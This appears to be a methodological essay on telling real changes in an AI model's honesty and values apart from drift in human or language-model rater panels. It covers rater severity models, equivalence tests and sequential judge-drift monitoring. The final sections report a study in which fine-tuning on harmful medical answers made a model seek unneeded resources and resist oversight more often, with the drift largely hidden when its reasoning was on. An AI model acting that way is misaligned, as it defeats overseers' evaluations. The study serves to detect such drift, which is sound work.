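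Pairwise choices cannot show whether all the models have become worse. If every model's latent score falls by 0.50 logits, the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the win rates. LMArena therefore has to fix the level of its scores by holding one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. Matches against a frozen model can show that newer models have declined relative to it, but not whether any of them is good enough. Gostev gives the example of asking two models for a joke. One may be less bad than the other but still not worth using.

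Changing who is on the panel can also change pairwise results if groups of raters prefer different models. Suppose group A prefers version 2 in 60% of choices and group B in 45%. If group A's share of the choices falls from 60% to 30%, version 2's overall win rate drops from 54% to 49.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Reweighting can correct this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds terms to each model's score for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group, then weights the results to match the census.

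Individual raters may also make inconsistent pairwise choices. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney cases in every session and found that people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, most often when the case involved many trade-offs. Such changes don't necessarily change the panel's average, but they make close comparisons noisy.

Overall scores can understate the difference between successive versions of one model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that, in the same Arena log, the log odds of one version beating another were 1.37 times what their Bradley–Terry scores predicted. If the scores give the newer version a 70% chance of winning, the true figure is about 76%. They suggest that voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. To measure how often version 2 beats version 1, evaluators should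 therefore have raters compare the two directly rather than infer the answer from their results against other models.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking raters for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable. In the honesty evaluation, the choice would show which version is more honest even if the panel had become stricter or more lenient. The acceptability ratings, corrected using frozen models, would show whether either version met the March standard for honesty.

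## Changes that one severity number cannot describe

Evaluators who correct ratings with frozen models or stored answers usually estimate one shift in severity and apply it to everything. This works if the raters' standards shifted equally for everything they judge. If the raters became stricter about only one fault, the correction is too small for that fault and too large for the rest.

A single correction depends on invariance. Kelcey, McGinn and Hill (2014), in *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments*, define it for raters: people with the same latent score should have the same chance of each rating, whoever rates them. In a repeated evaluation, the condition has to hold across rounds and AI models as well:

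$$P(\text{rating}=k\mid\theta,\ \text{rater},\ \text{round},\ \text{model})=P(\text{rating}=k\mid\theta).$$

Raw ratings fail this condition whenever one rater is harsher than another. The many-facet Rasch model requires only that, after the analyst adjusts for each rater's severity in each round, what the rater is judging makes no further difference.

Differential rater functioning breaks this weaker condition. To describe it, the analyst adds a term μ for the extra severity of rater r on criterion i in round t:

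$$\log\frac{P_{nirtk}}{P_{nirt(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_{rt}-\mu_{irt}-\tau_k .$$

The values of μ for each rater and round average to zero across the criteria, so ρ is still the rater's average severity. A similar term for each pair of rater and AI model would describe a rater's dislike of one model's style.

Such differences are common even among trained raters. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that raters of the German-language test were fairly consistent overall, but much less consistent across criteria than across examinees.

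### A panel that becomes harsher on flattery

Suppose a panel judges each answer as acceptable or not on four criteria: accuracy, harmlessness, clarity and freedom from flattery. In March, version 1 has a latent score of 1.00 on each criterion and the panel's severity is 0. By September, the panel is 0.80 logits harsher on flattery and unchanged on everything else. Version 2 matches version 1 on the first three criteria but flatters users more, so its true score on the fourth is 0.40 lower. The September panel also rescores version 1's stored answers.

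| Criterion | Version 1 in March | Version 1 rescored in September | Version 2 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmlessness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freedom from flattery | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

An analyst who allows only one severity per round averages the four shifts in version 1's scores, concludes that the panel became 0.20 logits harsher, and adds 0.20 to all of version 2's scores.

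| Criterion | True change in the AI model | Uncorrected change | After the single correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Harmlessness | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Freedom from flattery | −0.40 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

All four results are now wrong. Version 2 appears to have improved on three criteria where it did not change, and its decline on flattery appears two and a half times as large as it was. The average over the four criteria is still correct at −0.10, so an analyst who reports only that average will not notice the errors.

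With the μ term, the panel's average severity rises by 0.20, and μ changes by +0.60 for flattery and −0.20 for each of the other criteria. Adding the two gives the true shifts of 0.80 for flattery and 0 for the others. But if the AI model can also change by a different amount on each criterion, every criterion has its own unknown constant. The analyst then needs rescored answers, or another anchor, for flattery itself. Without one, the whole −1.20 change could be due to the model.

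Separate corrections also need more data. If the panel gives each version 400 ratings on flattery in September, the estimated decline of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.14. If it spreads those 400 ratings evenly over the four criteria, the standard error doubles to 0.28 and the decline could easily be due to chance.

### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

Organisational researchers met a similar problem when they surveyed employees before and after programmes to improve the workplace. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in the answers. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them. Alpha change is real change in whatever people are rating. Beta change is recalibration, as when someone rates a behaviour 2 before the programme and identical behaviour 3 afterwards. Gamma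 change is redefinition, as when "peer leadership" comes to mean something different to the raters.

All three can occur when people rate an AI model:

| Kind of change | Ratings of harmlessness | Ratings of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Real change (alpha) | The new version gives more dangerous instructions | The new version makes more false statements |
| Recalibration (beta) | Raters mark down the same risky advice more heavily | Raters mark down the same exaggeration more heavily |
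| Redefinition (gamma) | Raters start to count encouraging emotional dependence as harm | Raters start to count leaving out an awkward fact as dishonesty |

Medical researchers use similar categories for patients' reports about their own health. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) illustrate recalibration with a patient who rates back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic and rates the same back pain 3. Their example of redefinition is a patient who, after a depressive disorder, may come to see exhaustion as part of mental health. They also describe an intermediate case, reprioritization, in which the components stay the same but their importance changes. After a car crash, for instance, good relationships may matter more to someone's quality of life than physical functioning.

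Greater strictness about flattery can be just recalibration when raters score flattery separately, but it changes what the verdict measures when they give a single verdict on honesty overall. Suppose 20% of version 1's answers and 40% of version 2's flatter the user, and the versions are otherwise alike. The panel accepts 73.1% of answers without flattery in both March and September, but its acceptance rate for flattering answers falls from 64.6% to 45.0%.

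| Standard applied | Version 1 accepted | Version 2 accepted | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 71.4% | 69.7% | −1.7 |
| September | 67.5% | 61.9% | −5.6 |

Rescoring version 1's answers in September gives the lower row. This row correctly compares the versions under September's idea of honesty, but the difference it shows between them is more than three times as large as under March's. To estimate the upper row, the analyst has to know which answers flatter and how the March panel treated them.

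Bedeian and colleagues consider a comparison across a redefinition virtually meaningless, unless the programme was meant to produce that redefinition. This is right for a single trend line from March to September, because no change in severity can turn one concept into the other. But comparing two versions of an AI model is still meaningful if the same raters apply one definition to both. An evaluator can publish a result under each definition if some raters can still apply the old one, which is more likely if the March rubric was detailed or if narrow criteria were scored separately from the start.

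To detect recalibration, Bedeian and colleagues ask people to rate ideal conditions as well as actual ones on both occasions. An ideal should not change just because the workplace did. They then predict each person's second set of ideal ratings, Y, from the first, X:

$$Y=a+bX .$$

If b is 1 but a is not 0, all the ratings have moved by the same amount. If b differs from 1, the scale has stretched or shrunk. A weak correlation between the two sets of ratings suggests redefinition, though errors in giving or scoring the questionnaire could also weaken the correlation.

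The method's main weakness is that people's ideals may change. Stored answers work better because their text is fixed, so an analyst can regress the September scores on the March scores for the same answers. But noise in the March scores pulls the slope towards zero. If noise makes up a fifth of their variance, the expected slope is 0.8 even when the raters' standards have not changed. Noise also weakens the correlation between the two sets of scores. The analyst should therefore compare the slope and correlation with those for two raters who scored the same answers in March.

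Even then, the pattern may have more than one explanation. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that reprioritization and non-uniform recalibration, in which the response options within a question shift by different amounts, may be mistaken for each other. Asking raters for a short reason with each rejection helps distinguish the explanations. If they begin to reject answers for a fault they never mentioned before, redefinition is more likely.

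### Interaction terms and the hate-speech raters

The most direct test for differential rater functioning is to fit the model with μ, called an interaction term, and see which of its values differ from zero. Sachdeva and Boudol used such terms to compare nine language models with human raters. They started from a scale calibrated on 11,143 people's ratings of 50,070 social media comments on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for mass killing, and included whether it was hate speech overall.

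Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' latent scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity on that scale. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a rater with low severity flags comments readily. All nine language models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater.

A single severity for each language model left out much of the difference:

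| What varied | How the language models' severity changed |
|---|---|
| Question | All nine were readier than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but most were less ready to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or mass killing |
| Order of the questions | Reversing the order made four of the nine significantly less ready to flag comments, by 0.27 to 0.61 logits |
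| Group targeted | All nine were readier than expected to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less ready to flag comments about gay people |

Of the 90 interaction terms for questions, 30 were significant, while chance would produce only about nine even at a 10% significance level. Of the 126 terms for groups, 82 were significant. The largest effect of question order, 0.61 logits, is bigger than the 0.51-logit drop in the honesty evaluation. An evaluator who reorders a rubric between rounds could mistake an effect of that size for a change in the AI model.

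Two comments show how human raters and language models differed. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of the humans considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the language models. The other described violence against disabled people. Similar shares of humans and language models considered it violent, but 75% of the humans also saw a call for mass killing, compared with 11% of the language models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the language models read the gravest questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly. This looks more like a difference in definition than in strictness.

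Agreement statistics hide most of this. The language models agreed with one another more than the humans did on nine of the ten questions. Their agreement with the median human response, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. Kappa was lowest for hate speech and dehumanisation, which marked them as problem questions, but it could not show that the language models said yes too often on one and too rarely on the other.

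The interaction terms are measured relative to the human raters, who may be biased themselves. If the human raters were too slow to flag comments about Muslims, accurate language models would appear too quick to flag them. The terms also need a lot of data. Wind and Ge (2021), in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, point out that most scoring programmes collect only one or two ratings per performance, which makes differential rater functioning hard to detect. In the flattery example, if a rater gives 40 ratings of version 1's answers on that criterion in each round, the standard error of the rater's estimated shift is about 0.48 logits, so even a true shift of 0.80 could go undetected. Estimating one shift per criterion for the whole panel is more practical, because with ten such raters the standard error falls to about 0.15.

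A change in the prompts, rather than in the raters, may also cause an interaction. In their study of the programming tutor, Shin and colleagues gave each criterion its own term for whether the student had supplied enough information, such as code or error messages. The effect was modest but varied by criterion. If users supply the prompts and begin to include less information, scores may fall on only some criteria, even though neither the raters nor the AI model has changed.

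### Dropping or loosening unstable anchors

Another remedy is to drop unstable anchors, as testing programmes do with raters who have moved relative to the others. The analyst should drop one anchor at a time, starting with the worst, and recalculate the link after each, because a single large shift moves the average and makes stable anchors seem to have moved too. *Measuring Change over Time with a Rasch Rating Scale Model* (1997) describes a related use of anchors, to separate changes in people from changes in questionnaire items and in how people use the rating scale.

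In AI evaluation, this procedure can remove the evidence that the analyst needs. For example, the panel that gives one overall verdict on honesty has become harsher on flattering answers, so the stored flattering answers stand out and the analyst drops them. The remaining anchors show no drift, and the analyst attributes the whole fall from 71.4% to 61.9%, or 9.5 percentage points, to version 2. The difference between the versions is 1.7 points under March's standard and 5.6 under September's. A testing programme can discard a leaked question because the leak has nothing to do with pupils' ability. Before discarding unstable anchors, an AI evaluator should find out what they have in common and whether the new model's answers share it.

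Under partial invariance, the unstable items stay in the model with separate values for each group, and the stable items link the groups. Kelcey and colleagues object that this requires some items to be invariant across all groups, and there may be none. If each rater is a group, the method also requires a separate model for every rater, which is impractical when there are many raters and few criteria.

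An alternative is to assume approximate invariance. Every item may work a little differently for every rater, but the analyst assumes that these differences are scattered around a common average. No item has to be perfectly stable, and estimates for raters with little data also draw on the other raters' data.

Kelcey and colleagues applied this to 39 raters who scored the lessons of 150 mathematics teachers on four criteria. The raters differed on every criterion, despite about 16 hours of training and weekly calibration exercises. Adjusting for these differences, rather than only for overall severity, moved 23% of the teachers into a different quarter of the ranking.

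To check which scores were more valid, they correlated them with the test gains of each teacher's pupils:

| Adjustment for raters | Correlation with pupils' gains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Overall severity | 0.14 |
| Overall severity and differences by criterion | 0.17 |
| Differences by criterion only | 0.20 |

Adjusting for overall severity did not help, so Kelcey and colleagues questioned its value. But the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from 0.01 to 0.33, so chance could account for all the differences in the table.

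Approximate invariance suits many small differences, a use supported by simulations that Kelcey and colleagues cite, but it is less suitable for one large shift. Suppose an analyst treats March and September as the groups and expects each criterion's severity to vary by about 0.20 logits between them. The rescored answers show a shift of 0.80 on flattery, with a standard error of 0.15. The model shrinks that estimate to about 0.51 because a shift of 0.80 is unlikely under the expected variation. Version 2's decline on flattery is then estimated at 0.69 instead of 0.40.

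### Conversions that vary along the scale

If raters have stretched the scale, an analyst can replace the single correction with a conversion that depends on the score. For example, a March score of 6 might become a 5 while a 3 stays a 3. The conversion can be a straight line or any curve that never falls as the March score rises.

Converting old scores to new ones cannot work when answers with the same old score need different new scores. Suppose two answers scored 5 in March, and the September panel gives 5 to the plain one and 3 to the flattering one. Any conversion turns both March scores into the same number, so it cannot match both September scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, prove a general version of this for judges that score a weighted sum of qualities. If the old and new judges weight the qualities in the same proportions, a conversion can reproduce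 the new scores. If the proportions differ and the answers are varied enough, the judges will rank some pairs in opposite orders, and no conversion can reproduce the new scores.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether corrections fitted to a few anchor items work on other items. Successive versions of language models scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion from old to new scores on 24 anchor proposals, then applied it to other proposals. They had decided in advance that it should remove at least two-thirds of the average gap between versions. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, and negative values mean the new version was more lenient than the old scores implied.

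| Judges | Gap on other proposals | Gap after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | −0.06 | −0.74 |

The correction failed for both pairs. For Qwen, it overshot and left a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it created a large gap where there had been almost none. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to determine the slope of the line.

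More representative anchors helped one pair much more than the other. Zhang and Yang refitted the correction on random samples from a pool of 220 proposals and tested it on the rest, 200 times for each sample size.

| Judges | Proposals used for fitting | Median share of the gap removed | Samples that removed at least two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24 | 64% | 47% |
| Qwen | 80 | 81% | 77% |
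| Gemma | 24 | 9% | 15% |
| Gemma | 80 | 25% | 23% |

Gemma's shift depended on the proposal's quality. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. These shifts mostly cancelled, leaving an average of only 0.11. A steeper conversion could describe this pattern if the old scores distinguished weak proposals from strong ones. But the old scores correlated only weakly with reviewers' ratings of soundness (at most 0.35, compared with 0.59 for the new version). Part of the change was therefore an improvement in judgment, which a conversion of the old scores cannot reproduce.

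More flexible conversions either barely reduced the error or increased it. With 40 anchors, a straight line reduced the typical error in predicting the new Qwen's scores from 0.83 to 0.81 points, and a free-form rising curve increased it to 0.85. For Gemma, the error was 1.01 points with no conversion, 1.20 with the line and 1.37 with the curve.

Some of this error is noise that no correction could remove. When Zhang and Yang had the judges score the pool a second time, Qwen's changes on individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 with its changes in the first round. Gemma's correlated at 0.81, so its uneven changes were mostly real. Gemma's results are therefore stronger evidence against a single conversion than Qwen's.

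The judges' written reasons suggest that more than their strictness had changed. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the old and new versions' reasons. Among proposals whose score changed by at least one point, the two versions gave essentially the same reasons for 46% with Qwen and 19% with Gemma. In the other cases, the new version had usually found different faults. No human checked these comparisons, but they suggest that recalibration explains only a minority of the changes.

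Corrections fitted to the anchors can carry over to the pool when the new judge ranks items in roughly the same order as the old one. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 but ranked the anchors similarly. For 32.7% of the pool, the two judges disagreed before correction on whether the score reached 6. Correcting with a rising curve fitted to 48 anchors reduced this to 19.1%. The anchors still understated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

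A severity correction estimated on one subject can be wrong for another. The new Qwen was 0.33 standard deviations more lenient than the old one on the research proposals, but showed no clear shift when reviewing computer code. The severity of Sunkavalli's essay judges also differed between Brazilian and English essays.

Human panels may behave differently from these judges, but the same check works for them. An evaluator can fit the correction on some of the rescored answers and test it on the others, separately for strong and weak answers and for each criterion. The test answers should include the kinds of answer the new model gives most often, because a correction that works on version 1's plain answers may fail on version 2's flattering ones.

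## Deciding whether the model's values changed

Rescoring the stored answers in the honesty evaluation gave an estimated shift of 0.40 logits for the panel and an estimated change of −0.11 logits for the model. The evaluator has to use these estimates to decide whether the model changed, the panel changed, both did or neither did. Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to decide.

| Verdict | The model | The panel |
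|---|---|---|
| Model change | Changed | Stable |
| Panel change | Stable | Changed |
| Both | Changed | Changed |
| Undetermined | Unclear for the model, the panel or both | |

Every verdict except the last includes a claim about the model and a claim about the panel. An evaluator who reports a panel change is also reporting that the model stayed the same, and needs evidence for that too.

The panel's shift of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.70, so the panel did become harsher. The interval for the model's change, −0.40 to 0.18, includes zero, so the ratings are not enough to determine whether the right verdict is "panel change" or "both". Many evaluators would still report "panel change" because the model's change is not statistically significant.

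### Why a non-significant difference does not show stability

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a difference can fail to reach significance because it is tiny or because there are too few data to detect it. If the panel had rated each version only 40 times, the standard error would have been 0.46, and even a true decline of 0.80 logits would usually have gone undetected. An evaluator who treats a non-significant result as proof of stability is therefore more likely to call a changed model stable when there are fewer ratings.

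An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out changes that large in either direction. Suppose the margin is ±0.2 logits, which is nearly five percentage points at September's acceptance rates. The two tests are

$$z_{\text{decline}}=\frac{-0.11+0.20}{0.15}=0.60,\qquad z_{\text{gain}}=\frac{-0.11-0.20}{0.15}=-2.07 .$$

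We can conclude that the model is stable, at the usual 5% level, only if the first number is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645. The ratings rule out an improvement of 0.2 logits or more but not a decline of that size, so the test does not show that the model is stable. The 90% confidence interval (−0.36 to 0.14) gives the same answer, because it does not lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

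Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls a result undetermined when it is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it. A result can also be both significantly different from zero and equivalent to it. If a huge evaluation estimated the decline at 0.05 logits with a standard error of 0.02, the decline would be statistically significant but too small to matter under this margin.

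A difference of similar numerical size can pass an equivalence test if the measurement is precise enough. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners' ratings of two AI systems differed by 0.115 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval, from 0.002 to 0.229, was inside the chosen margin of ±0.25.

The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterward can always be made wide enough to contain the interval. This evaluation would pass with a margin of ±0.4. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed AI model performed as well as the original and found that no numerical margin had been stated in advance for any of them. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the decision at stake. For a developer,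 the margin could be the smallest decline in honesty that would delay a release.

### How many ratings would be enough

Lakens gives a formula for the sample an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero. For acceptance rates P₁ and P₂ and a margin of m logits, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{m^2}\left(\frac{1}{P_1(1-P_1)}+\frac{1}{P_2(1-P_2)}\right).$$

The 1.645 sets each test at the 5% level, and the 1.282 gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing both. With September's acceptance rates and a margin of 0.2, n is about 1,850 ratings of each version, but the panel gave 400. Singh's version of the formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 and requires only 1,330, but an unchanged model would then pass both tests only 60% of the time.

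The requirement is much larger if the model has changed slightly:

| True change in the model (logits) | Ratings of each version for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,850 |
| −0.05 | 2,400 |
| −0.11 | 6,600 |
| −0.15 | 21,300 |
| −0.20 or worse | No number is enough |

These figures assume independent ratings, which is optimistic because each rater judges many answers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings of social media comments to find how many it takes to tell one AI model from a slightly worse one. When they accounted for each batch of comments having its own raters, the number rose from 500 to 1,000 on some measures of performance and to 2,500 on others. In the honesty evaluation, each rater judges both versions, so differences in how harsh raters are overall largely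 cancel, but a rater's reaction to one version's style does not.

Comparing the two versions' answers prompt by prompt reduces the sample size needed. If the verdicts on the two answers to a prompt differed 30% of the time, instead of the 46% expected from unrelated verdicts, the required sample would fall from 1,850 to about 1,200. Singh found that pairing cut the required sample to roughly a quarter for compressed models, but a compressed model gives mostly the same answers as the original. Successive versions of a model are likely to differ more.

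Adding prompts is also better than collecting more ratings of the same 200 answers. Nine ratings per answer would measure precisely how the panel judges those answers, but provide little information about how the model handles other questions.

### Testing after every new rating

Ordinary tests produce many false alarms if the evaluator repeats them after every few ratings and stops when the result is clear, because each test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Evaluators may want to test this way because they don't know the true change in advance.

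Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which the feature they tested had no effect on people's choices. They tested for an effect at the 5% level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the surveys, at least one test gave a false positive.

Their solution uses a betting score, which is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. An evaluator can therefore watch the score continuously and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole evaluation. With this kind of score, the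 false alarm rate in the simulated surveys stayed below 5%.

### Li's sequential method

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses betting scores to separate a change in an AI product from a change in the language model that rates it (the judge). Before monitoring begins, the evaluator sets aside a fixed set of answers with human scores (the anchors). The judge scores every anchor, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.

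During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new answers. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a persistent change in the gap must come from the judge. With the judge's score y and the human score h both on a scale from 0 to 1, Li rescales each gap and updates the wealth W:

$$g_i=\frac{y_i-h_i+1}{2},\qquad W_i=W_{i-1}\times\bigl(1+\lambda_i(q-g_i)\bigr).$$

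Here q is the baseline value of g, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier gaps. This account is a bet that the judge has become harsher. A second account, with g − q in place of q − g, is a bet that the judge has become more lenient.

Suppose the judge starts by scoring 0.10 above the human labels, so q is 0.55. It then becomes harsher and matches the labels, so g falls to 0.50. With λ at 2, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.10. If every gap were exactly 0.50, the wealth would pass 100 after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary, so passing 100 usually takes more anchors.

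Li allows a total false alarm risk of 10% across ten accounts, one for each direction on each of the five criteria. Each account may therefore have a 1% risk, so the threshold for its wealth is 100. This bound on the risk holds at every moment and does not require the gaps to follow a normal distribution.

A separate set of accounts bets that scores on the product's new answers have fallen. A harsher judge lowers those scores too, so this alarm alone does not show which of the two changed. Li handles this with a guard window, a waiting period that gives the anchors time to raise their own alarm:

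| Alarm on new answers | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |
| Yes | Not by the end of the guard window | System |

If the new answers trigger an alarm at item 600 and the anchors trigger one at item 750, a 50-item window gives the verdict "system" and a 300-item window gives "judge". A longer window delays some verdicts but does not increase the risk of a false alarm on the anchors.

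Li tested the method on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (assistant answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items.

| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unchanged anchor streams, betting score | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on the same streams, rolling test | 75% | 67% |
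| Switch to a more lenient judge model, detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt for the judge, verdict "judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Real decline in the product, verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The rolling test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares the most recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every new anchor score. Because it tests so often, it raised an alarm on most streams where nothing had changed.

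The results for the stricter prompt, which used a window of 300 items, are the best evidence for the attribution rule, because a harsher judge can look like a worse product. The rule's performance depends on having enough anchors. In another test, Li simulated a larger shift in the judge and used a window of 50 and only 50 anchors, rescoring one every 20 items. The rule wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers.

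The method has no verdict of "both". In half of the 120 streams with the stricter prompt, the product had also declined, and Li counts "judge" as correct there, reasoning that nobody should trust an alarm from a changed judge. This is a sensible precaution, but a verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't show whether the product changed too. To find out, the evaluator can have the changed judge score old and new answers together. A verdict of "none" does not show stability either, since the method missed 17 of the 60 real declines in assistant answers.

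### Using the method with human raters

An evaluator who uses a human panel can use stored answers as anchors even without expert labels. The labels affect every gap and the baseline equally, so they cancel when the evaluator measures the average change, though they still help by reducing the variation between anchors. Other parts of the method require the rater to be a language model.

Li's judge has one stored score for each anchor, so as long as the judge does not change, its average gap exactly equals the baseline. People are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person rated the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 once and 54 another time.

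Random inconsistency of this kind does not bias the betting score, but it makes the baseline uncertain. If the baseline is slightly wrong, even an unchanged panel will eventually trigger an alarm, because any persistent difference from the baseline makes the score grow. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having several raters score each anchor at the start and by designing the bets to detect only shifts larger than a set tolerance.

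Li's streams also contained about 240 anchor scores from 200 anchors, so some anchors appeared more than once. Repeating anchors is harmless when the rater is a language model with no memory of its earlier scores, but not when the raters are people, who may recognise an answer.

Li considers a single judge. With a panel, the average gap can shift depending on which raters score the next anchors. Assigning anchors to raters at random prevents this as long as the panel's members stay the same. Molitor and colleagues treat all of a respondent's answers together as one independent unit, so a panel of ten raters would provide only ten units, which is too few for the large-sample approximations in their method.

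Human panels may also score too few anchors to detect drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, one annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. Among 80 hidden repeats, only two of that annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, so the repeats alone barely showed the rise.

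### From adjusted scores to values

Suppose a larger round of the honesty evaluation shows a decline of 0.40 logits after rescoring, with a standard error of 0.10. To attribute this to the model's answers, the evaluator needs five premises:

| Premise | How it can fail | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The anchors are unchanged | A stored answer becomes outdated, or a vendor alters a frozen model | Remove prompts whose correct answers change, and compare several frozen models |
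| Raters are blind to the version | The answer's style or an old reference reveals it | Ask raters to guess the version |
| Invariance holds | Raters have become harsher on a fault that one version has more often | Estimate the shift for each criterion and kind of answer |
| Prompts and settings are the same | The new version runs with a different system prompt or length limit | Run the old version again under the current settings |
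| The difference exceeds sampling noise | There are few ratings, or the evaluator tested repeatedly | Use a confidence interval, or a betting score when testing repeatedly |

In the original evaluation, the argument fails at the last premise because the difference of −0.11 is smaller in magnitude than its standard error. In the larger round, the difference is four standard errors, so the premise holds. If the other premises also hold, the evaluator can conclude that version 2's answers to these prompts are less honest by the standard the panel applied to both versions.

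This conclusion is only about the model's answers. People usually use "values" to mean tendencies that hold across many situations, such as admitting ignorance instead of inventing a fact. To draw a conclusion about values, the evaluator needs a sixth premise, that the rated answers reflect such a tendency and that the model would also show it outside the test.

A real decline in a model's scores does not always mean that its values changed. Version 2 may make more false statements because its factual knowledge is worse, which is a loss of ability. A model's tendencies can also change without affecting its answers in the test.

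### Drift that appears only in some settings

The second kind of failure appeared in an experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan further trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers.

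Kaplan then asked the models about unrelated matters. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested self-interest, or whether the model would take resources or powers that its task did not require. Other sets tested whether it accepted human oversight and whether it refused harmful requests. A language model classified each reply as aligned or not, and a second, the graded judge, scored replies from 1 to 7. Each model answered every question twice so that Kaplan could check that the measured difference between its two sets of answers was close to zero.

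The table gives the change in Qwen's share of aligned replies about self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on (percentage points) | Reasoning off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model seemed unchanged with its reasoning on. The graded judge's average fell by 0.02 points, and the 90% interval lay within ±0.11, which passes an equivalence test with Kaplan's reference margin of ±0.3. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned replies 30 percentage points less often, and the graded judge's average fell by 1.74 points.

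Part of the problem was that the scale had little room at the top, since the graded judge gave a 7 to 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice. Near 100%, a small change in percentage points can also be a large change in logits. The classifier's result with reasoning on was within ±3 percentage points, but a fall from 96.6% to 93.7% is about 0.65 logits, more than three times the margin in the honesty evaluation. But the drop with reasoning off was about 1.7 logits, so lack of room cannot explain the whole difference.

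The graded judge also missed a change that the classifier detected. With reasoning on and entirely harmful training data, Qwen refused 62.3% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% after training on correct advice. The graded judge's average score fell by 0.18 points, which chance could explain. The judge may have missed the change partly because it scored only one of the two replies to each request.

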